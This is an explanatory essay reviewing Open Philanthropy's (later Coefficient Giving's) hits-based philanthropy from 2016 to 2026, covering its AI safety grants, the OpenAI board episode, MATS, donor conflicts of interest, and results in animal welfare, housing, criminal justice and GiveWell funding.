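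In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Toner then left the board. The directors had the legal power to remove him but could not uphold the decision against opposition from employees and investors. A board seat may still have helped by getting the leadership to spend time on safety, but board discussions are private, and outsiders cannot know what would have happened without Karnofsky on the board.

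In January 2023, before that crisis, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karnofsky in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* about the risk that some of his giving did harm. Karnofsky agreed that faster AI progress was bad, all else being equal, but did not accept that OpenAI was a negative force. He thought it had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He also thought it was a mistake to judge the grant by OpenAI's overall effect, because much of the grant's purpose was to take part in early decisions. His sentence ranking the grant against others is garbled in the published transcript, so it is unclear how highly he rated it. Elsewhere in the interview he described his job as finding ten things to do and having nine of them "fail embarrassingly" in the hope of one big hit, but he did not present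 OpenAI as one of the nine.

### Paying for people

Most of Open Philanthropy's early AI grants were meant to get more technically skilled people thinking about the risks of AI. Karnofsky argued in 2016 that a larger field would be useful even if the first research projects led nowhere. In EA Global's *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)*, he said he was especially pleased with a fellowship for early-career AI scientists. The fellowship provided training, and he hoped it would also show other researchers that working on safety was a good career move.

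The best-known of these grants went to what began as a student side project. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a group connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative for a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The programme had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. It grew into ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, or MATS. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 scholars, and accepts 4 to 7% of applicants, and that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

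With the money it gave OpenAI, Open Philanthropy could have made 120 grants the size of that first one. If one of them had grown into another MATS, many people in the field would probably call the money well spent. Unlike the board seat, the figures also give outsiders something to check.

They don't settle how much good MATS has done. A programme that rejects more than nine in ten applicants will have able alumni whatever it teaches, and some of them would have found jobs in safety anyway. Getting people into the field is also only a step towards the real aim of making a catastrophe less likely, which a count of alumni can't measure. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, chose MATS for his letter because it had done well, and he disclosed in the letter that his wife had joined its staff in December 2025.

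### More money and fewer signatures

In 2024 Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety team gave $46 million, which Berger later called a slow start. He wrote that in early 2025 better AI models were making it easier to test safety ideas by experiment, so the field lacked money and people more than it lacked promising research directions. The team published a detailed call for proposals and gave $157 million in 2025, in more than 200 grants.

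The wider total, which covers technical safety, security and field-building, rose even faster in 2026. Emily Oehlsen, Coefficient Giving's president, reported the increase in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published around the start of September.

| Year | Committed to AI safety, security and field-building |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| 2026 | over $1 billion expected |

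In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. In March, Berger had warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time starting organisations that could absorb more money later. Oehlsen said the giving was urgent because transformative AI might arrive within a few years and because she wanted the field to be ready for a wave of new donors.

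The organisation's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new group led by the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving. It is more than five times the size of the OpenAI grant. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are misaligned, will receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will receive $68 million over three. These grants are still risky, since nobody knows whether alignment research will succeed in time. But Redwood and Epoch have track records, which make it easy to see why a funder would back them. The 2019 grant to a few students was closer to the kind of idea Karnofsky thought most people would overlook.

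Coefficient Giving has also changed who must agree to a grant. In the process Open Philanthropy described in 2016, an investigator first needed approval to express "strong interest" to a charity, so that the charity would not waste time on a hopeless application. Tuna and Karnofsky then both had to approve the grant, though they hoped eventually to do little more than check a claim or two. Karnofsky wrote in *Projects, People and Processes* that they would ideally find people who would make the decisions he and Tuna would make if they had more expertise and time. In 2026 a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator.

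The new rule therefore carries out the old plan. It also saves time, which Coefficient Giving now lacks more than money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, written by its staff, says that when it hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. In one case, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute meant to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after first speaking with its founder, the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman.

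Fewer people now have a chance to catch a mistake. In 2016, two people who had not investigated a grant had to find it acceptable, and one of them was the donor. Now one colleague can be enough, even though the grants are much larger. Giving up some scrutiny for speed is reasonable if transformative AI is a few years away and delay is the greater danger, but otherwise Coefficient Giving will have reduced scrutiny unnecessarily.

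### The donor's reputation

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation that supports the AI safety community, claims that its donors' tolerance for risk became a serious limit on Open Philanthropy around 2023 or early 2024. Aceso Under Glass' *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025) summarises his view as being that Moskovitz grew more worried about his reputation, which narrowed Open Philanthropy's choices. On this account, even a good project now had to pose an obviously low risk to his reputation, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The podcast's hosts called the episode with Habryka one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response.

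Moskovitz had already objected to this description of his motives. Commenters on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* quoted his earlier replies, in which he called "PR risk" too narrow a way to think about the decision. He said he was also short of energy, attention and political influence, which he described as "more finite than capital." He wrote that he could not know all of his grantees but could not separate himself from responsibility for them either. Habryka thought these replies broadly confirmed his own account.

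The two sides disagree about motive more than about what happened. Both describe a donor who withdrew from some work for reasons other than how much good each dollar would do. Moskovitz's reasons can fit an expected-value calculation that counts the months of his attention a controversial grant can take up, as well as the money. Karnofsky had expected many hits to be controversial, and a funder that must avoid controversy will miss some of them, whatever its motive. The growth in AI spending does not refute Habryka's criticism, because a funder can give away far more money while avoiding unpopular ideas.

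More donors could loosen this limit, since one might fund a grant that another refuses. In 2025 Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, more than twice as much as the year before. Berger expected that having more donors would bring a "natural and somewhat appropriate temptation" towards caution, but said he wanted to keep making bets that seem weird.

### Money from Anthropic

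Much of the new money may come from people who grew rich by building AI. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many of its employees share Coefficient Giving's concerns. Berger and Oehlsen both wrote of a coming surge in philanthropy, though neither named Anthropic. The two organisations already have close ties. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, according to the Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*, and joined Anthropic the following year.

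The 2016 post dealt with a program officer who might be too generous to a friend. Gifts from Anthropic's staff would create a different problem. Coefficient Giving pays for groups that test AI models, study the companies' conduct and advise governments on AI regulation. If those groups come to depend on donors whose wealth rises with Anthropic's share price, they may hesitate to publish a damaging result or support a law that would hurt the company. This could happen without any donor asking for it, because a director may hope for a large gift the next year.

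Refusing gifts from Anthropic's employees could leave useful safety work unfunded. These donors understand the technology better than most philanthropists do, and they no longer profit from shares they have already given away. But Karnofsky's safeguards offer little protection against the conflicts of interest these gifts create. Telling decision-makers about a friendship, or consulting a colleague who does not share it, works when only one staff member has the tie. It works much less well when many of the field's funders, advisers and future employers have a stake in the same company. Outsiders would then need to know who holds which stakes, and Open Philanthropy stopped publishing its staff's personal ties to grantees in 2017.

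## Results outside AI and the comparison with GiveWell, 2016 to 2026

Nobody can yet observe whether a grant has made an AI catastrophe less likely. Open Philanthropy's other causes offer a better test of hits-based giving because their results, such as changes in the number of prisoners, caged hens and new homes, are easier to count. Even in those causes, a run of failures may be only bad luck. A funder that makes 100 independent grants, each with a 1% chance of becoming a hit, has about a 37% chance of getting no hits. It would need to make around 300 such grants to reduce that chance to 5%.

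### Why nobody has counted the hits

In December 2016, Peter Wildeford offered $1,500 for a study of how often such bets succeed. He worried that a funder that chose badly would in effect be giving at random, and that the average project might do less good than bed nets. He suggested adding up the successes of the ten largest foundations from 1975 to 2000 and dividing by their total spending. If the result was about as good as GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people, he would be largely convinced.

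A volunteer took on a more careful version in March 2017, and the fee rose to $2,000. The study would compare five large aid funders that took big risks with five that relied on evidence. Wildeford and a colleague would rank 40 of their grants without knowing who had made them. That August, Wildeford reported that the study was not feasible. Most foundations had no public digital record of their grants, and the records that existed typically began after 2000. Nobody seems to have completed the study since.

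Open Philanthropy could have supplied this kind of data about itself. It had expected to publish an in-depth review of each grant, but by 2018 it had changed its mind because, it explained, many long shots fail without anyone having made a mistake, so tracking each one closely taught it little. Staff would instead phone grantees about every six months and note changes in their expectations, lessons about how to give, and major milestones that had made the world better or worse. They would prioritize publishing the especially informative cases.

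One of those cases was a programme to find seasonal farm work in the United States for 150 Haitians. It placed 58 in 2016, and Open Philanthropy did not renew the grant. Two of the farms then secured 59 visas for Haitian workers without Open Philanthropy's help, so Open Philanthropy admitted that it might have stopped too early.

The argument against reviews is sound for a single grant but much weaker for hundreds. With a list of 300 projects, each with a 10% chance of success, readers could check whether roughly 30 had succeeded. Open Philanthropy published mainly the clearest cases, so outsiders could not make that count.

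GiveWell has moved in the opposite direction, and in 2025 it began publishing "lookbacks", which compare what it expected from a finished grant with what happened. For a lookback on bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, GiveWell checked the Against Malaria Foundation's monitoring against a national household survey and a survey of its own, and paid for interviews with people ranging from health officials to village mothers. Because provinces hold their net campaigns at different times, researchers could compare children born at different points after a campaign. They found that the campaigns cut the risk of death by about a quarter, in line with GiveWell's assumption. GiveWell reviews only some of its grants this way, and reviewers would have far less to measure for a policy research grant.

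Without such reviews, "hits-based" can become an excuse for any grant. This concern came up on the Effective Altruism Forum when a user criticised Open Philanthropy's grant to a group called Helena, partly because the group seemed to lack expertise in the field. A defender pointed out that Open Philanthropy openly takes risks. Another commenter replied that this might excuse inexperience, but that a funder still needs a specific reason to think a project could be a great success. That seems the right test, since in the ideal grant Karnofsky described in 2016, the specialist could explain why the strange idea might work.

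### Farm animals, the Federal Reserve and housing

The 2016 post drew examples from farm animal welfare, macroeconomic policy and criminal justice reform. Farm animal welfare is the best candidate for a hit. Open Philanthropy hired Lewis Bollard to lead this work in 2015, when he was only a couple of years out of law school, and wrote publicly that he might not have enough experience. By 2018, campaigners had persuaded more than 200 US companies, including the 25 largest grocers, to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that the pledges would affect about 225 million hens. Open Philanthropy had provided most of the campaigns' funding, $3 million, or about 1.3 cents per hen.

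Open Philanthropy cautioned that much or all of this success may have been inevitable after the first pledges, which companies made before its money arrived. But even if the grants account for only 1% of the success, the cost is still just $1.33 per hen. The bigger uncertainties are whether companies keep their promises and how much better a hen's life is outside a cage.

Coefficient Giving now says that its work has improved the lives of over 3 billion farm animals, and projects another 10 billion over the next ten years if the reforms last. This is the funder's own count, and it does not exclude improvements that would have happened anyway. Even so, the cost per animal is low enough that the bet on Bollard looks like a success to anyone who gives the suffering of chickens much weight, though not to someone who gives it none.

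Open Philanthropy has much less to show for its grants on macroeconomic policy. In 2014 and 2015 it funded Fed Up, a campaign by the Center for Popular Democracy to influence the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Over the following year the campaigners found partners in all 12 cities with a regional Federal Reserve bank, met 10 of the 12 regional presidents, and attracted press coverage at the Federal Reserve's annual symposium. Open Philanthropy renewed its support for 2016 and again for 2017. The meetings gave the campaign access, but they are not evidence that the Federal Reserve set interest rates differently. Open Philanthropy classed them as an update to its expectations rather than as impact. Coefficient Giving's March 2026 list of its biggest wins mentions neither macroeconomic policy nor criminal justice.

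The list does include housing. In 2015 Alexander Berger, then the program officer for US policy, began funding the "Yes in My Backyard" (YIMBY) movement, which campaigns for cities to allow more homes. One grant let Brian Hanlon, a US Forest Service employee who volunteered in his spare time, become a full-time organiser. Hanlon later founded California YIMBY, which helped win SB 79, a 2025 state law allowing apartment buildings near frequent public transport. Berger wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2025 that the law could lead to hundreds of thousands more homes.

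So far that is a forecast, since developers still have to build the homes. High rents might also have led California to reform without Open Philanthropy, and Berger is judging grants he made himself. Reviewing the events of 2023, including earlier housing laws, he had called Open Philanthropy's role "sometimes modest". Still, a small early grant to a volunteer who then built a major advocacy group is close to what Karnofsky had in mind.

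### A vaccine, and a late start on lead

Open Philanthropy also helped pay for late-stage trials of R21, a malaria vaccine that the World Health Organization recommended in 2023. Coefficient Giving lists this as a win, but gives much more of the credit to Katharine Collins, who co-invented the vaccine as a graduate student and later joined its staff. Other funders may be willing to pay for a vaccine's late-stage trials, so the main difference the grant made may have been to save time. Even so, the time saved could matter a great deal, since malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024.

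The people who pay for a vaccine's doses also deserve some of the credit for it. Gavi (2026), an international alliance that supplies vaccines to poorer countries, announced up to $214 million from GiveWell for its malaria vaccine programme. If every organisation involved claims full credit for every child protected, their combined total will far exceed the number of children protected.

A funder's failed grants do not include the good grants it missed. A funder that accepts many failures so as not to miss a hit should worry most about this kind of mistake. Berger counted the slow start on lead poisoning among Open Philanthropy's largest regrets. Open Philanthropy's first investigations had made the problem look very promising, but it missed several chances to fund work on it sooner. Coefficient Giving now has a fund for reducing lead exposure.

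Berger credited the biosecurity field-building that Open Philanthropy had funded before COVID-19 with some meaningful accomplishments. But he called the world's response to the pandemic "deeply suboptimal" and said that the necessary reforms had largely not followed.

### GiveWell's charities become harder to beat

Whether these results justify the approach depends on what else the money could have bought. In 2015 Open Philanthropy compared its grants with cash transfers through GiveDirectly, whose recipients lived on about $290 a year. The average American lived on more than $34,000. If doubling a person's income does the same amount of good whoever they are, a dollar does roughly 100 times as much good for the recipient as for the American. Open Philanthropy called this "100x" and treated it as the minimum for its grants.

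By 2019 that bar looked too low. GiveWell had found charities that it rated 5 to 15 times as cost-effective as cash and that could still use more money. Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* therefore suggested a bar of about 1,000x and checked the organization's own work against it. Open Philanthropy had made roughly 300 grants in US policy and scientific research, worth almost $200 million. Staff found advance estimates of cost-effectiveness for 33 of the largest, which together were worth $73 million.

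All 33 estimates reached 100x, but only eight reached 1,000x. More than half of the money covered by those eight went to one project, Target Malaria, which is developing genetically modified mosquitoes. The estimates were probably too high, because program officers made them for grants they already wanted to recommend and often left out adjustments that GiveWell makes routinely, such as allowing for research that other scientists cannot replicate.

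Open Philanthropy also gave the hits-based reply that a few very successful grants could make up for the rest. Weighted by grant size, the 33 estimates averaged slightly more than 1,000x. If one or two of the large science grants did ten times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's charities, the whole portfolio would do more good per dollar than those charities. But the comparison then depended on a few very uncertain estimates, the kind that Karnofsky's 2011 formula reduces most.

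Open Philanthropy began hiring researchers to look for better causes, and it became more doubtful that policy or science grants meant to help only people in rich countries could meet the new bar. It did not announce a sudden change of direction.

### Leaving criminal justice reform

That doubt applied to criminal justice reform, on which Open Philanthropy spent about $200 million between 2013 and 2021. Chloe Cockburn, its first program officer, said in a 2020 interview that the organisation rated the work about a quarter as valuable as giving to GiveWell's top charities, though she rated it higher.

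In 2022 the researcher Nuño Sempere published a harsher estimate. He imagined a national campaign costing $2 billion to $20 billion, with a 1 to 10% chance of cutting the prison population by 25 to 75%. If the campaign succeeded, it would bring the reform forward by 5 to 50 years. He added guesses about how bad a year in prison is and how much of the credit belonged to others, then ran all the ranges through a simulation. The result was a cost of $1,300 to $290,000 per year of healthy life, compared with $90 to $800 for the Against Malaria Foundation using the same method.

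Sempere first reported an average of $76,000 for prison reform, but readers pointed out that he had averaged the wrong quantity. Dividing the average cost by the average benefit gives about $8,200, compared with $245 for bed nets. Even certain success would only lower the prison reform figure to about $330 if his other inputs stayed the same. His result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that reform costs billions, and narrower campaigns could do better. He estimated about $840 for a campaign to close Rikers Island, a large New York jail. He left out any effect on crime and the money that governments would save on prisons.

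By then Open Philanthropy had already left criminal justice. In 2021 it turned its programme into a separate organisation, Just Impact, and gave it $50 million. Sempere noticed that about half of the $200 million had come after the 2019 post, and wondered whether politics or the donors' preferences explained the delay.

In its reply, Open Philanthropy said the programme's budget had stayed at about $25 million a year from 2017, and that the apparent jump in 2019 came from recording multi-year grants in full at the start. Open Philanthropy had left slowly on purpose, because grantees will not expand, and good program officers will not take the job, if they expect a funder to walk away. It had also learned a lot about funding policy work from Cockburn, and hoped Just Impact would raise much more money from other donors.

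These are good reasons for a slow exit, but it cost about $100 million, counting two more years of the budget and the gift to Just Impact. At $5,000 per life, a figure Berger has used for the best-studied health programmes, that money could have saved around 20,000 lives. In return, Open Philanthropy got whatever the criminal justice grants achieved and kept its reputation as a reliable funder. Hits-based giving makes such exits harder, because a funder that relies on the judgment of its program officers has to promise them time.

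### Grants of middling risk

When Open Philanthropy separated from GiveWell, Berger expected its best grants to be either very safe or very risky. Safe grants, such as those for bed nets, let a funder see results and improve. Very risky grants give poor feedback, but the chance of an enormous success makes up for it. He thought a funder should avoid projects in between, which carried some risk and gave weaker feedback than safe grants without the upside of very risky ones.

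In his 2025 article he wrote that he had changed his mind and now thought a funder could find excellent grants at any level of risk. He cited other funders' long record in global health research and Open Philanthropy's own results in housing policy. His new view is closer to that of Karnofsky in 2016, when he favoured neither risk nor safety.

It is still hard to know how good the riskier grants are. According to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025), staff at the two organisations assessed samples of each other's grants. Ratings of GiveWell's grants were only 11% higher under Coefficient Giving's method than under GiveWell's. But Coefficient Giving rated its own grants about three times as high as GiveWell did, compared with 1.27 times in a similar exercise in 2022. GiveWell tends to be more sceptical about whether a policy grant will succeed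 and how long its effects will last.

Coefficient Giving gave both views equal weight and admitted it was probably a little biased towards its own work. If GiveWell is right, a typical grant in that sample does a third as much good as its grantmakers believe.

### A billion dollars for GiveWell

In December 2025 Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. Seven months later it raised this to $1 billion, nearly as much as it had committed to them over the previous decade. The main reason given in Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) is that Good Ventures and other donors are likely to give much more in the next few years, so the cheapest ways to save a life may soon have plenty of funding. A dollar should therefore do more good now than later, and charities need time to hire and expand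 before they can use larger sums.

Good Ventures had also long wanted to spend faster. Advances in AI added to the urgency, because safe and very powerful AI might make the world so much richer that it would need less health aid. Sending the money to GiveWell was convenient because Coefficient Giving could rely on GiveWell's research instead of investigating hundreds of grants itself.

Coefficient Giving lowered its funding bar for global health and wellbeing from about 2,000x to about 1,000x so that it could spend more. In its current units, 1,000x means that each dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. For health projects, the change raised the most it would pay for each year of healthy life saved from $50 to $100.

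GiveWell measures grants in multiples of its own benchmark, and earlier in the year it had lowered its threshold from 8 to 6 times that benchmark. By Coefficient Giving's conversion, its new bar of 1,000x is about 4.5 on GiveWell's scale. GiveWell was therefore still turning down grants that Coefficient Giving's bar would allow, which was a reason to send it more money. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell's announcement, reports that its research team had grown from 38 people to 79 in two years, and that the lower threshold might allow about $90 million of extra grants in 2026.

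In September 2026, Coefficient Giving acknowledged in *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* that the plan's total depends on the price of very volatile assets, how much of that wealth the owners give away, and how much of their giving goes to global health. If this money does not arrive, charities that expanded in 2026 may have to shrink again.

Coefficient Giving had called the $1 billion a one-off surge, but on 30 November it promised another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028, including $2 billion for malaria. By then it had funded about $373 million of GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, according to *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026).

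Some critics objected to the July decision because of what else the money could do. *Eric Dalva's Quick takes* called it "a bad one", but Dalva was much less opposed after hearing that other causes might not lose funding because of it. Others worried about so much money passing through one organisation. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Jack Lewars argued for using the expected wave of donations to build a second large funder, because Coefficient Giving already had so much power over the groups that depended on it.

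The chief executive of Fortify Health, a charity that adds iron to flour in India and receives money on GiveWell's advice, welcomed the commitment but feared its side effects. In *$1 billion grant to GiveWell*, he argued that a funder in a hurry will favour large charities that can absorb money quickly over small ones trying new ideas. He added that it might also monitor its grants less carefully. Changes in anaemia, for example, can take up to a year to measure. A GiveWell employee replied in the comments that people had underestimated how much GiveWell could spend well, but agreed that its effect on smaller charities was an open question.

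The concern about new ideas is closest to Karnofsky's 2016 argument, since somebody has to fund projects before they have the evidence GiveWell looks for. Coefficient Giving still funds such projects, and in September it invited proposals for new funds led by people who would take charge of a single neglected problem.

In August 2026 Coefficient Giving (2026) announced what it called its largest grant, $276 million for the Against Malaria Foundation, which was GiveWell's first choice in 2011. Coefficient Giving is paying $212 million and GiveWell $64 million. The money will buy about 92 million nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where 10 of the 26 provinces had no funding for their next campaigns. GiveWell estimates in *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* that half of the nets would not otherwise reach anyone, and that the grant will prevent about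 67,000 deaths, or one for roughly every $4,100.

GiveWell's research also changed the plan. More than 80% of infants sleep under a net just after a campaign, but only about half do after two years and about 20% after three. Up to five provinces with especially high death rates will therefore get new nets after 24 months instead of 30. The campaigns will run from 2027 to 2029. GiveWell has hired an independent researcher to repeat its analysis of child deaths.
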